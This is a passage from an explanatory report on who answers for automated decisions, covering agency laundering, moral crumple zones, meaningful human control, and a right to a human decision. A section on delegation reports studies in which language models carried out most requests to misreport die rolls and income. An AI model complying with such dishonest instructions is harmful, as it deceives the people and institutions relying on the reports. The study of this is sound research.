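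The Irish Times (2023) reports Matthias's more recent view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This seems to assume that someone could be held responsible after all.

### Answering for the decision to deploy

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook edited by Nathalie Smuha, argues that responsibility does not require control over what happens. It gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not control the car when it hit him, but she is responsible because she knew that she might have a seizure, was able to weigh that risk, and chose to drive. On this view, someone is responsible if they helped to cause the harm, decided freely and had the relevant knowledge.

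The same reasoning applies to a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon. He can't know whom it will kill, but he knows it might kill civilians. If he never thought about that, he should have, because considering such risks is part of his job.

The reasoning is even more convincing for a benefits agency. The driver might have got home safely, but an agency that uses a tool on 10,000 appeals a year, with one draft in ten wrong, should expect about 1,000 wrong drafts. It can be nearly certain that some will get past the referees and that people will wrongly lose their benefit, even though it doesn't know who they will be.

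The chapter's examples treat the user of the technology as the most obvious culprit. In a benefits agency, that should mean the officials who bought the tool rather than the referee, whose employer requires her to use it. The officials could weigh the tool's risks and decide to accept them.

Matthias could reply that the driver had control when she picked up her keys. The two sides would then disagree mainly about when a person must have control, not whether responsibility requires it.

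The philosopher Maximilian Kiener raises a harder objection in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era*. He suggests that choosing to risk a bad outcome may not make someone responsible for it if the choice was justified. He also says that responsibility may require foreseeing the harm in some detail, not just knowing that such things sometimes happen.

The driver seems responsible largely because she should not have been driving. If she had gone five years without a seizure and her doctor had told her she was safe to drive, most people would call the crash an accident. Suppose an agency tests a tool carefully, finds that it makes half as many mistakes as the referees did, and lets people appeal quickly. Some people will still wrongly lose their benefits, though fewer than before, and it is hard to say what the agency did wrong.

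But someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame, as Kiener points out. The careful agency may deserve no blame for one claimant's loss and still have to tell her why it uses the tool and what went wrong in her case. The appeal to the decision to deploy therefore better supports the claim that someone always owes an explanation than the claim that someone is always to blame.

The handbook chapter concedes that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm, but what people can foresee changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and found that it spread much faster than he expected. When worms were new, one could argue about whether he had been negligent, but nobody today would accept surprise as an excuse. An official who set up automatic debt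 letters now could hardly claim to be surprised if many people failed to answer them.

The chapter also argues that a responsibility gap need not be a moral disaster. One reason to hold people responsible is to prevent the harm from happening again, but an engineer may be able to fix a program without being punished. Another is to affirm that the victim matters, but a funeral can do that without naming a culprit. John Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are worth having.

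These substitutes would give the warehouse worker only part of what she wants. The agency could fix the tool and repay her, but an engineer will look for the fault only if somebody has a duty to ask for this. If the agency apologised while insisting that nobody there was responsible, she could fairly question what it was apologising for.

### Hiding behind a system

Sometimes an institution uses a system to hide its own responsibility. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this *agency laundering*, after money laundering, in which criminals hide dirty money by mixing it with a legitimate business's takings. In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. She gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote her way, then tells her colleagues that the committee decided.

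On their definition, a person or institution launders its agency when

1. it is morally responsible for some area of activity,
2. it gives a system, a process or another person a causal role in that area,
3. it presents them as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability,
4. it thereby obscures its own causal role, and
5. it therefore fails to account properly for what happens.

Laundering is wrong mainly because the person fails to give a proper account. A head of department who used a committee because she believed in departmental democracy would not be laundering anything, even if she could guess the result. Her real decision would be to let the committee choose, and she could explain that decision openly.

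The Houston school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to identify "ineffective" teachers for dismissal, and defended it as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But pupils' progress is not the same as their teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association said in 2014 that most studies found teachers had only a marginal effect on the test scores that such systems use. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district was laundering its agency, because it told dismissed teachers that they were ineffective when its system could not establish that.

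### *State v. Loomis*

In 2013 a Wisconsin court convicted Eric Loomis of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, in connection with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included assessments from COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) says that the judge cited each assessment to justify six years in prison and five years of extended supervision.

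The company that owns COMPAS keeps its formula secret, so Loomis and the judge could see only the scores. The company's published materials show that the questions cover a defendant's usual grades at school and how hard he finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his arguments in 2016.

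| Loomis's objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He could not check the accuracy of a secret formula | Outside studies had tested the scores, and he could see his own answers and results |
| He had a right to an individualised sentence | A score that determined the sentence would raise a problem, but a judge may consider it alongside other evidence |
| The tool treated men and women differently | Men reoffend more on average, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both |

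The trial court may have laundered its agency. It was responsible for the sentence, let COMPAS influence it to some degree, and implied that the scores were fair and reliable by relying on them. It is less clear that the court hid its own role, because the judge also cited conduct that Loomis had admitted and his behaviour under earlier supervision, and said that these led him to a similar conclusion.

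Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was not laundering, relying heavily on the Supreme Court's opinion. The opinion requires judges to support any use of a score with independent factors, bars them from using scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and requires written warnings about the tool's limits. A Wisconsin judge therefore can't attribute a sentencing decision to the computer.

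This argument is persuasive about the rule but less persuasive about the sentence Loomis received. Rubel and colleagues accept that the judge may have given his own reasons for a conclusion that came from COMPAS, which would have hidden the software's role rather than his own.

The "independent" factors may not be independent either. COMPAS assessments draw partly on a defendant's criminal record. A judge who cites the record as support for the score may be counting the same convictions twice, and he can't check because the formula is secret. *Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that a judge can't give a prediction the right weight without knowing the reasons for it, so human supervision can't justify the use of an opaque tool. If the tool had a good record of accuracy, the judge might know how much to trust its scores on average, but he wouldn't know how much of a particular score repeated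 information he already had.

Claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a way to launder agency. Matthias also imagined a learning robot dog that runs into a small child. Suppose the manufacturer never properly tested whether the dog could knock a toddler over, then said that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. Rubel and colleagues would call that laundering, because the manufacturer has to explain why it sold the toy. They leave open whether genuine gaps exist. They disagree with Matthias mainly about which action needs explaining, the robot's collision or the company's decision to sell it.

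### The nearest person takes the blame

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had very little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a human operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor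 core melted.

Early newspaper coverage blamed human error and focused on the operators in the control room. Elish doesn't deny that they made the accident worse, but they did so because the information they had there was misleading. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe and chose not to shut the reactor down.

A benefits reviewer can be in a similar position. If she approves a wrong decision and a newspaper hears of it, the agency can truthfully say that a trained official approved it, without adding that she saw only a summary. Rubel and colleagues point out that a human in the loop can therefore be a means of laundering agency, just as software can. They cite Ben Wagner's description of reviewers who lack the time or training to judge well and have "responsibility but little agency". An agency could even use both excuses for the same decision, by telling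 the claimant that the system found a discrepancy and telling the reviewer that she approved the decision.

### Two minutes per case

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard for how much control there must be before it is fair to hold someone responsible. Their paper, which is mainly about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, sets two conditions for *meaningful human control*.

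The *tracking* condition requires the system, including its staff and procedures as well as its software, to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it acts differently when those reasons differ. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

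Neither condition requires anyone to predict every output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the premise that people can't control a machine if they can't foresee what it will do. They argue that a responsibility gap can arise when an institution designs a system badly, but that better design can often prevent it.

Suppose a welfare reviewer has two minutes for each case, or 240 cases in an eight-hour day. Software finds a £6,000 deposit in a widower's bank account and recommends stopping his benefit because he has too much money. A letter in his file shows that the deposit was an insurance payment for his wife's funeral, and such payments don't count under the agency's rules. The reviewer reads a one-page summary that omits the letter and approves the recommendation.

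We can test for tracking by asking whether the decision would change if the letter were removed from the file. Here it would not, because nobody read the letter, so the system fails to respond to the reason that matters most. Even a competent and kind reviewer can't take the funeral into account if she never learns about it. An agency could run this test on a sample of real files by adding or removing such letters and counting how often the decision changes.

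The reviewer doesn't understand the software well enough to pass the tracing test, because she doesn't know which kinds of letter it misses. Her manager might, if he has read the software's test results. The outcome of both tests depends on how the agency has arranged the work.

| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes per case, and nobody in charge has studied the software's errors | Fails | Fails |
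| Two minutes per case, set by a manager who knows the errors and accepts that he must answer for them | Fails | Passes |
| Software that handles funeral payments correctly, but nobody who understands what it can do or whom it may harm | Passes for this case | Fails |
| Twenty minutes per case, the whole file, and a reviewer who knows what the software tends to miss and that she must answer for the result | Probably passes | Passes |

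The widower loses his benefit under the well-informed manager, but he knows whom to complain to. He keeps it under the software that handles funeral payments, although the next person with an unusual file may find that nobody can explain what happened.

Tracking also depends on which reasons count as relevant. Software that stops every doubtful payment may respond very well to the finance department's reasons. Anyone who claims it fails the test has to argue that the widower's reasons matter more here, and the test can't settle that. Neither condition specifies how many minutes are enough.

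Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, sets more specific requirements for the reviewer, who must understand the system, know the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and have enough time to weigh them properly. Buddeberg doubts that institutions can always find such people.

Matthias dismissed the idea of human checkers in a footnote. One of his examples was software that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, and he argued that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. He didn't consider an agency that has experts and buys the machine so that each expert can spend less time on a case. The two-minute reviewer works for such an agency, which could give her more time if it were willing to pay for it.

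### Whom people blame

The philosophical arguments concern who ought to be responsible. Psychologists have studied whom people actually hold responsible, and their findings are mixed.

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, showed Americans short stories that were identical except for whether a person or an AI acted. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version. Six of the stories involved creative work that caused offence or broke the rules, such as a shocking advertisement or plagiarised song lyrics. When an AI rather than an employee had done the work, participants placed more of the responsibility on the company.

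The researchers suggest that delegating to employees gives managers a "firewall", because the blame for a failure falls on whoever did the work. Replacing the employee with an AI removes that protection, which could make cautious managers reluctant to automate. But the questions about the advertisements asked people to compare the company with whoever had designed the image, so anyone who thinks a machine can't be responsible could only choose the company when the designer was an AI. An offensive advertisement is also very different from a lost benefit, so the findings may not apply to decisions about benefits.

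This seems to conflict with Elish's account, in which blame falls on the lowest-ranking person in the system. The difference may be that the AI in these stories had replaced the employee, while the operators at Three Mile Island were still at the controls. If so, adding a reviewer to an automated system may again shield the agency from blame, even if the reviewer has no time to read the files. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with welfare decisions.

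Hidalgo and colleagues also found that people give machines less benefit of the doubt. In one story, either a politician or an algorithm must respond to a tsunami heading for a town of 10,000 people. The options are to save half of them for certain or to try to evacuate everyone, with a 50 per cent chance of success. When the evacuation failed, participants judged the algorithm much more harshly than the politician for the same choice. The public might similarly forgive a welfare clerk's honest mistake more readily than the same mistake by software.

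Reviewers' sense of responsibility matters too, because it may make them check more carefully. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flights and, whenever the drone got into trouble, had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group.

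Participants with one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with more, and felt that they knew less and had less effect on the outcome. But participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility, with no change reported in the abstract but a significant one in the results section.

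Leaving only one action also made people more accurate, because the AI always kept the correct action available. Reducing six actions to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy, so in this experiment the restriction helped only when it left the overseer no choice between actions. Participants with a single action could still reject it, but did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

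The last flight always ended in a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one failure. Participants answered the questions about responsibility straight afterwards. Those who had two or more actions to choose from felt more responsible, even though none of their choices could have prevented that crash. They may have been thinking of the earlier flights, where their choices did matter. But if the result holds for real reviewers, an agency could make them feel responsible just by adding a second button, without giving them more control. How far it holds is uncertain, because the participants were volunteers with no drone at risk.

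### Sharing responsibility

Buddeberg thinks the debate about AI pays too much attention to liability for harm already done. She draws on Karl-Otto Apel, who argued that people who can reason together share a responsibility that comes before any particular job. They must notice problems, discuss them, and make sure someone takes on the work of solving them.

She also uses Iris Marion Young's criticism of the idea that responsibility is only individual liability. Young observed that this idea lets people excuse themselves by pleading ignorance, blaming their employer, or pointing out how little one person could have changed. Young's "social connection model" adds a responsibility shared by everyone whose actions help to keep an injustice going, and by those who benefit from it. This challenges Matthias's inference from "no individual had enough control" to "nobody is responsible".

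The reviewer in the welfare office can't change the two-minute limit by herself, but she can report that letters go unread. The software company can tell the agency which documents its product tends to miss, and members of parliament can ask how long each review takes.

If everyone is responsible, nobody in particular may act. Apel's view partly answers this worry, because one of the shared duties is to make sure specific people get specific tasks, and people with more power to act carry more of the responsibility. Young also meant shared responsibility to supplement individual liability, not replace it. Even so, shared responsibility is more useful for preventing the widower's loss than for dealing with it afterwards, when he needs to know which office will pay him back.

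*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) treats ethical failures involving AI as failures of governance, and locates responsibility "unambiguously in human actors and institutions". It reaches this view by comparing modern AI with artificial servants in older stories, including the Golem of Jewish legend and Talos, the bronze guardian of Greek myth. These stories show that people have long worried about handing authority to artificial agents, but they can't establish that someone is responsible for every harm. The paper's claim is therefore better read as advice about how to assign responsibility.

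A more direct argument starts from what an institution knows. The referee in the worker's appeal did not know that a letter was missing, and the developer did not know which cases the tool would get wrong. But the agency may have had the letter in its post room, the error rate in its contract and the review times in its management reports. A single person who knew all this and still signed the ruling would clearly have been responsible.

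Rubel and colleagues think it plausible that a group can act for reasons, and so can be asked to account for what it did. If they are right, the agency can owe the worker an answer even if none of its staff deserves blame. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can be responsible in a way its members are not, and Coeckelbergh traces a company's responsibility back to humans. On either view, a manager who chose the two-minute limit still has to explain that choice. If he said only that "the agency" was responsible, he would be laundering his own part in it.

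## Is something lost even when the automated decision is right?

Suppose Nevada fixes its tool so that it finds every letter, cites the right law and reaches the same rulings as the state's best referees, and someone at the agency accepts responsibility for how it works. The warehouse worker loses her appeal anyway, because a good referee would have refused her too. Some philosophers think she may still have a complaint, even though the tool made no mistake and she has someone to hold responsible.

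### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka argues that some decisions need a person to *bear their moral weight*. A judge who sends a man to prison for life has to choose the correct sentence and also endorse it as her own judgement about him, knowing what it will do to his life. If she only reads out a sentence that a system produced, nobody has endorsed it in this way, even if every expert would have chosen the same one.

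The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are entitled to *recognition respect*, a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall for the respect we owe people simply because they are moral agents, whatever we think of their merits.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, respecting them in this way requires a moral agent to take up the decision and bear its weight.
3. AI systems can't do this, because they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share.
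4. Handing such a decision to an AI system therefore denies the person recognition respect, whether or not the decision is correct.

Susienka applies this to relationships that already involve duties, such as those between doctors and patients or judges and defendants. Most of the argument depends on the second step. Many people would mind learning from an automated letter that their insurer won't pay for a life-saving treatment, even if they accepted the reason. But they may mind only because they want to hear bad news from someone kind, in which case a hospital could send a sympathetic nurse to deliver the machine's decision. Susienka would say this falls short because the nurse would be reporting a decision that no one had taken up. It is hard to see how to convince someone who thinks the nurse is enough.

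She also argues that people deserve a judgement about their own case, not a report about people like them. Allport made a similar objection to statistical prediction, and Hill's reply applies to both. She goes too far when she writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, since a patient with a 90 per cent chance of dying has good reason to put his affairs in order.

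The argument is compatible with consulting a machine. A doctor who reads its recommendation, thinks about her patient, comes to agree and tells him herself seems to bear the weight of the decision. Susienka objects to passing on a decision without making it one's own, though she doubts that reviewers under pressure would often do more than pass it on.

She thinks outsourcing also diminishes the person who does it. She draws on John Dewey, who held that democracy depends on citizens having a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. People who leave serious decisions to machines may come to believe that they have little to contribute.

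Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, for example when the alternative is a long delay, and that someone who has suffered biased treatment might prefer a machine. The loss of recognition therefore has to be weighed against other things, and she doesn't say how much weight it should get. If automated bail hearings kept 50 harmless people a year out of jail, most of them would probably be willing to give up the recognition.

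### Condemning someone on behalf of a community

*Justice by Algorithm* gives a more specific reason to want people in charge of criminal sentences. It compares two imaginary judges, Judge Judy, who weighs each case herself, and Judge Joe, who always follows a program that chooses sentences as well as she does. The article draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's observation that prison differs from a parking fine partly because it expresses condemnation. A longer sentence expresses stronger condemnation, which shows victims that their community takes their rights seriously.

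Joe doesn't condemn anyone when he sentences them, because he hasn't considered whether one crime was worse than another. He could explain why he adopted the program, but not why he gave a particular burglar six years instead of four.

One remedy would be to make judges understand and assess every recommendation. The article argues that this is unlikely to work reliably, because the software may be secret or too complex, and judges may trust it too much. Control by just any human wouldn't be enough either, since a private company's programmers have no standing to condemn a burglar on the public's behalf. The article therefore proposes *meaningful public control*, which requires people entitled to act for the community to remain responsible for each sentence. They don't have to be judges. A public agency could qualify if it deliberately designed a program to punish some crimes more severely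 and understood how the program did so.

This is less demanding than Susienka's view, because it could allow a court in which no human considers the defendant individually. It also applies to fewer decisions, since it covers only those that condemn someone, as a finding of fraud does but refusing someone a liver doesn't. Most of the fraud findings that Michigan's computer made alone were wrong, but it may have accused some 6,000 people correctly, and no official had concluded that they were dishonest either.

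The argument also assumes that the state has the standing to condemn. The article cites Tommie Shelby, who argues that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes may lack that standing. A state without it would lose less of value by automating sentencing.

### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and wants public debate to settle which ones. She cites Huq as another advocate of such a right, but he rejects it as a general principle.

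Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision. Human decisions might be more accurate across the population, or people might need to take part and give their reasons. Machines might fail to reason properly about the individual, or automation might harm society more widely. He finds that none of these justifies a general right, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of outcomes, so that about 30 of every 100 people with a score of 30 per cent go on to reoffend. Huq's proposed right also covers due process, privacy and equality.

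Insisting on human judgement can lead to worse decisions. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the human decisions that replaced it succeeded far less often. He also describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious person eventually found the error. Her case shows why someone should check, but a more accurate automated system would have helped her just as much.

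However, Huq makes a large exception for decisions that involve morally charged judgements, which he thinks institutions shouldn't leave to machines. The worker's appeal may fall under this exception if the result depends on whether a mother at a hospital bedside deserves to be excused. Huq might then agree with Susienka that a person should decide her case, but his reason would be that the task is unsuitable for a machine, while hers would be that using one wrongs the worker.

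In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2023) argues that the debate about AI judges has concentrated on whether they would apply the law correctly and has neglected explainability, answerability and reciprocity. But he doesn't think these considerations show that AI could never properly replace a human judge.

Stern, an appeal judge in New South Wales, writes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* (2024) that most jurisdictions seem to hold strongly that AI should not replace judicial decisions, at least for now. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually prefer decisions by AI. A right based only on what people now prefer would then lose its basis, but Susienka's would not. She cites a 2021 poll in which over half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and treats it as a reason to ask why people trust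 one another so little.

### What an official can do that a rule can't

These arguments assume that the system decides as well as good experts do. But a system that applies a general rule may match them in nearly every case and still fail in the few where a good official would depart from the rule.

Leila, a hypothetical hospital cleaner, is behind with her rent. Her council pays a £1,200 emergency grant to tenants whose income over the past three months averaged less than £1,600 a month. She received £1,400, £1,400 and £2,150, an average of £1,650, so the software rejects her application. Any official who applied the rule as written would do the same. Whether an official should make an exception depends on why she received an extra £750 in the third month.

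The £750 may have been back pay that the hospital owed her from last year. The council meant to help people who can't pay their rent out of current earnings, and Leila currently earns £1,400 a month. Nobody thought about back pay when writing the rule. An official who understands the rule's purpose can leave the £750 out and pay the grant. Software might never receive this information, because the form may have a box for income but none for the reason it went up. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision.

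Alternatively, Leila may have earned the £750 by working overtime and lent it to her brother, who gambled it away. The rule then works as the council intended, because she could have paid her landlord. An official might still decide that she and her children shouldn't lose their home just because she trusted her brother. This would be *mercy*, which means treating someone more leniently than the rule or its purpose requires. Leila could ask for mercy, but she would have no right to it.

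Finally, the official may have refused four other cleaners that month, all because of overtime. Leila lost a £1,200 grant because her total income was £150 over the limit, so she would have been better off turning down some shifts. The official might conclude that the rule itself is unjust. An exception for Leila wouldn't help the next cleaner, so the official would have to raise the problem with someone who could change the rule. Susienka argues that having to apply laws to particular people keeps open the question of whether the laws are good. She quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it.

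Software could do some of this work. Once someone noticed the problem with back pay, the council could add an exception to the program. An analyst could count the applicants who narrowly missed the limit faster than any official would notice them. A language model given the rule's purpose might even pick out the back pay without further help. If it did this as reliably as a good official, unforeseen circumstances would no longer be a reason to prefer the official.

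Mercy is harder to automate. The council would have to decide in advance what kinds of people the software should let off, and those people would then qualify for the grant under the rules. That might be a better rule, but giving them the grant would no longer be an act of mercy.

### Prejudice and hurry

An official who has the power to help Leila can also use it to favour people he likes. Suppose 100 applicants narrowly miss the income limit, and 50 of them have foreign-sounding names. The official makes exceptions for only 5 of those 50, but for 15 of the others. He may have a good reason for every exception. But a strict rule would have treated the two groups alike, and nobody he refused could tell from their own refusal letter that anything was wrong.

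Human decisions can vary for trivial reasons. *Justice by Algorithm* cites a study which found that judges were more likely to grant parole just after lunch, although other researchers have disputed the study's explanation. Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, argues that automation can remove this sort of capriciousness by applying rules consistently, and can leave a record for reviewers to examine.

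The people who ask for exceptions may not be the ones who most need them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical case in which most of the parents who appeal their children's grades are wealthy, and the low grades were correct. If human reviewers give in to these parents, the appeals will add errors.

Human decision-makers don't always offer recognition either. The Cigna doctors who reportedly signed denials in batches didn't bear the moral weight of those decisions, so their patients would have lost no recognition if software had signed instead. Susienka could reply that the doctors were failing in a duty, and that the insurer could have given them time to fulfil it. That is a good reason to demand better working conditions. But if an institution will never provide them, keeping a human in the job gives the patient only a small chance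 of recognition.

### The last intensive-care bed

Susienka says a decision that changes another person's life shouldn't leave us unmoved. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the burden of making some decisions does more harm than good, and that machines could spare people from it.

Danaher is concerned with *tragic choices*, in which two moral duties conflict and a person can't fulfil both. Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left for two patients, aged 50 and 80, who will both die without it. Danaher, drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, thinks the doctor's duty to the patient she turns away doesn't disappear just because she has good reasons for choosing the other. He thinks moral conflicts are like conflicts between desires, not conflicts between beliefs. Someone who looks up her wedding date and finds that it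 was a Saturday stops believing that it was a Friday, but someone who chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York may still wish she had gone to New York. Similarly, the doctor may feel that she failed the other patient even if she chose well.

He describes three ways of coping. People may convince themselves that there was no real conflict, but this avoids the truth. They may make the decision and accept responsibility for it, which can bring guilt and unfair blame for a choice that had no right answer. Or they may pass the decision to somebody else, who suffers instead. Social media companies, for example, pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that users don't have to.

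Giving the choice to a machine could remove the burden without moving it to another person, because a machine doesn't suffer. This only works if people don't then hold the doctor responsible for the machine's decision. Danaher therefore thinks we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap.

He concedes that people who delegate too often may lose their ability to make moral decisions, and that institutions might call an ordinary choice tragic to avoid responsibility. He therefore wants institutions to deliberate openly before delegating a decision, and to delegate only if they are confident that the system is reliable and accounts for the moral trade-offs. If the system causes serious unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the people affected. Even with these safeguards, giving up human responsibility is a loss, which he calls a "meta-tragedy".

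The argument is harder to defend when people chose the machine's weights. Suppose the bed would give a 50-year-old a 30 per cent chance of living another 30 years, and an 80-year-old a 70 per cent chance of living another 8. A machine that ranks patients by their chance of survival gives the bed to the 80-year-old. One that ranks them by expected years of life gives it to the 50-year-old, whose expected gain is 9 years (0.3 × 30) compared with 5.6 (0.7 × 8). If a hospital committee set the machine to rank by expected years, the committee made the tragic choice in general terms before either patient arrived.

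Danaher considers a similar objection, that writing values into a machine makes the trade-offs more explicit and so increases the burden. He accepts that this can happen, but replies that developers can also build systems that combine many factors without showing how much weight each one gets, and that this opacity is sometimes an advantage.

This reply fits badly with his requirement that institutions be confident about how the system handles the trade-offs. A hospital can't inspect weights that nobody can see. It could test the machine on thousands of invented pairs of patients, but if it then approved the results, it would again be choosing who should get the bed.

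Part of the argument holds, because a committee can take its time and share the responsibility, and the doctor on duty at three in the morning doesn't have to choose between two people she has met. But a printed protocol would also spare her that choice, as would drawing lots, which Danaher supports in some cases where the claims are evenly balanced. The machine's particular advantage is that it can use more facts than a doctor or a short protocol could. There also need not be a responsibility gap, because the committee can answer for the weights.

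This arrangement might preserve some of the recognition that Susienka wants. The doctor could honestly tell the 80-year-old's daughter that her father's life mattered as much as the other patient's. Susienka might object that the doctor had not made the decision. But if the choice had no right answer, acknowledging the father's claim may be more important than having personally rejected it.

Danaher's argument doesn't apply to most of the decisions in a benefits office. Nevada can pay the warehouse worker without taking anything from her neighbour, so deciding her appeal isn't a tragic choice in his sense. He thinks many decisions about scarce resources are tragic, but officials often cause the scarcity. If a council could afford to help 80 tenants at risk of eviction but funds only 50 places, it can't excuse turning away the other 30 by calling the choice tragic.

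### What delegation does to the person who delegates

The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the term *moral deskilling* for the loss of moral abilities through lack of practice. An official who hears from people like Leila every week learns which excuses to believe and when a rule is doing harm. An official who only signs refusals drafted by software gets less of this practice, even if she still knows the benefit rules thoroughly.

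In a 2014 paper, Vallor argued that technology could also improve people's moral skills. For example, software could show the official how unevenly he had been making exceptions. The evidence for moral deskilling is much weaker than for loss of technical skill. Danaher and Susienka warn of it but offer no measurements. Moral deskilling would be hard to measure because researchers would first have to agree on which moral decisions were right.

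*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on a different effect, on people's honesty. In several of them, participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on, so they could make money by lying. In the first main study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it in one of three ways.

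| How participants reported the rolls | Participants | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 152 | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | 142 | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | 150 | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 | About 15% |

A second study of 801 people used the same four groups but let participants in the three machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study.

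The researchers suggest that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the lie. Someone who tells a machine to report a six whenever she rolls a two can hardly deny what she is doing, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The 15 per cent figure may exaggerate the difference, because only the setting at the accuracy end of the seven-point dial counted as honest, so anyone who tried to compromise counted as a cheat. The main results still held when the researchers used a continuous measure of honesty.

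In the third study, 390 people wrote ordinary instructions to both human and machine agents. They didn't ask the machines to cheat more often than they asked the humans to. But in this study and a later one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for complete dishonesty, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. The most effective way to reduce the models' compliance was to end the user's instructions by explicitly forbidding the particular lie.

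The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the compliance rates may be out of date. The results in the table don't depend on these models, because they come from machines that ran simple programs.

Other experiments suggest that delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents in a game about avoiding a shared loss. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people who could choose another person to donate for them tended to pick whoever would give least. Delegating to a person can therefore make people less generous too.

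It isn't clear how far the dishonesty results apply to institutions. The participants were Americans working alone online for a few cents, while an official usually has colleagues, auditors and a salary that doesn't depend on the result. But officials also set goals and leave the details to others. A manager who would never write "refuse people who qualify" might tell a system to reduce spending by 10 per cent without asking how.

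The compliance results may matter more, because an institution that replaces its staff with software that follows nearly every instruction also loses the people who might refuse or complain. Colleen Taylor could warn her managers about Robodebt because she still worked there.

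## What can law and design do to keep supervision real?

Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt had no effect because nobody above her had to act on them. Legislators in Europe and California have tried to make human supervision compulsory, but many of their rules apply only if a machine made the decision by itself, and the organisations concerned usually say that a person was involved.

### When a score counts as the decision

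Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that sets safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

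An organisation could try to avoid all this by splitting the work with another organisation. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

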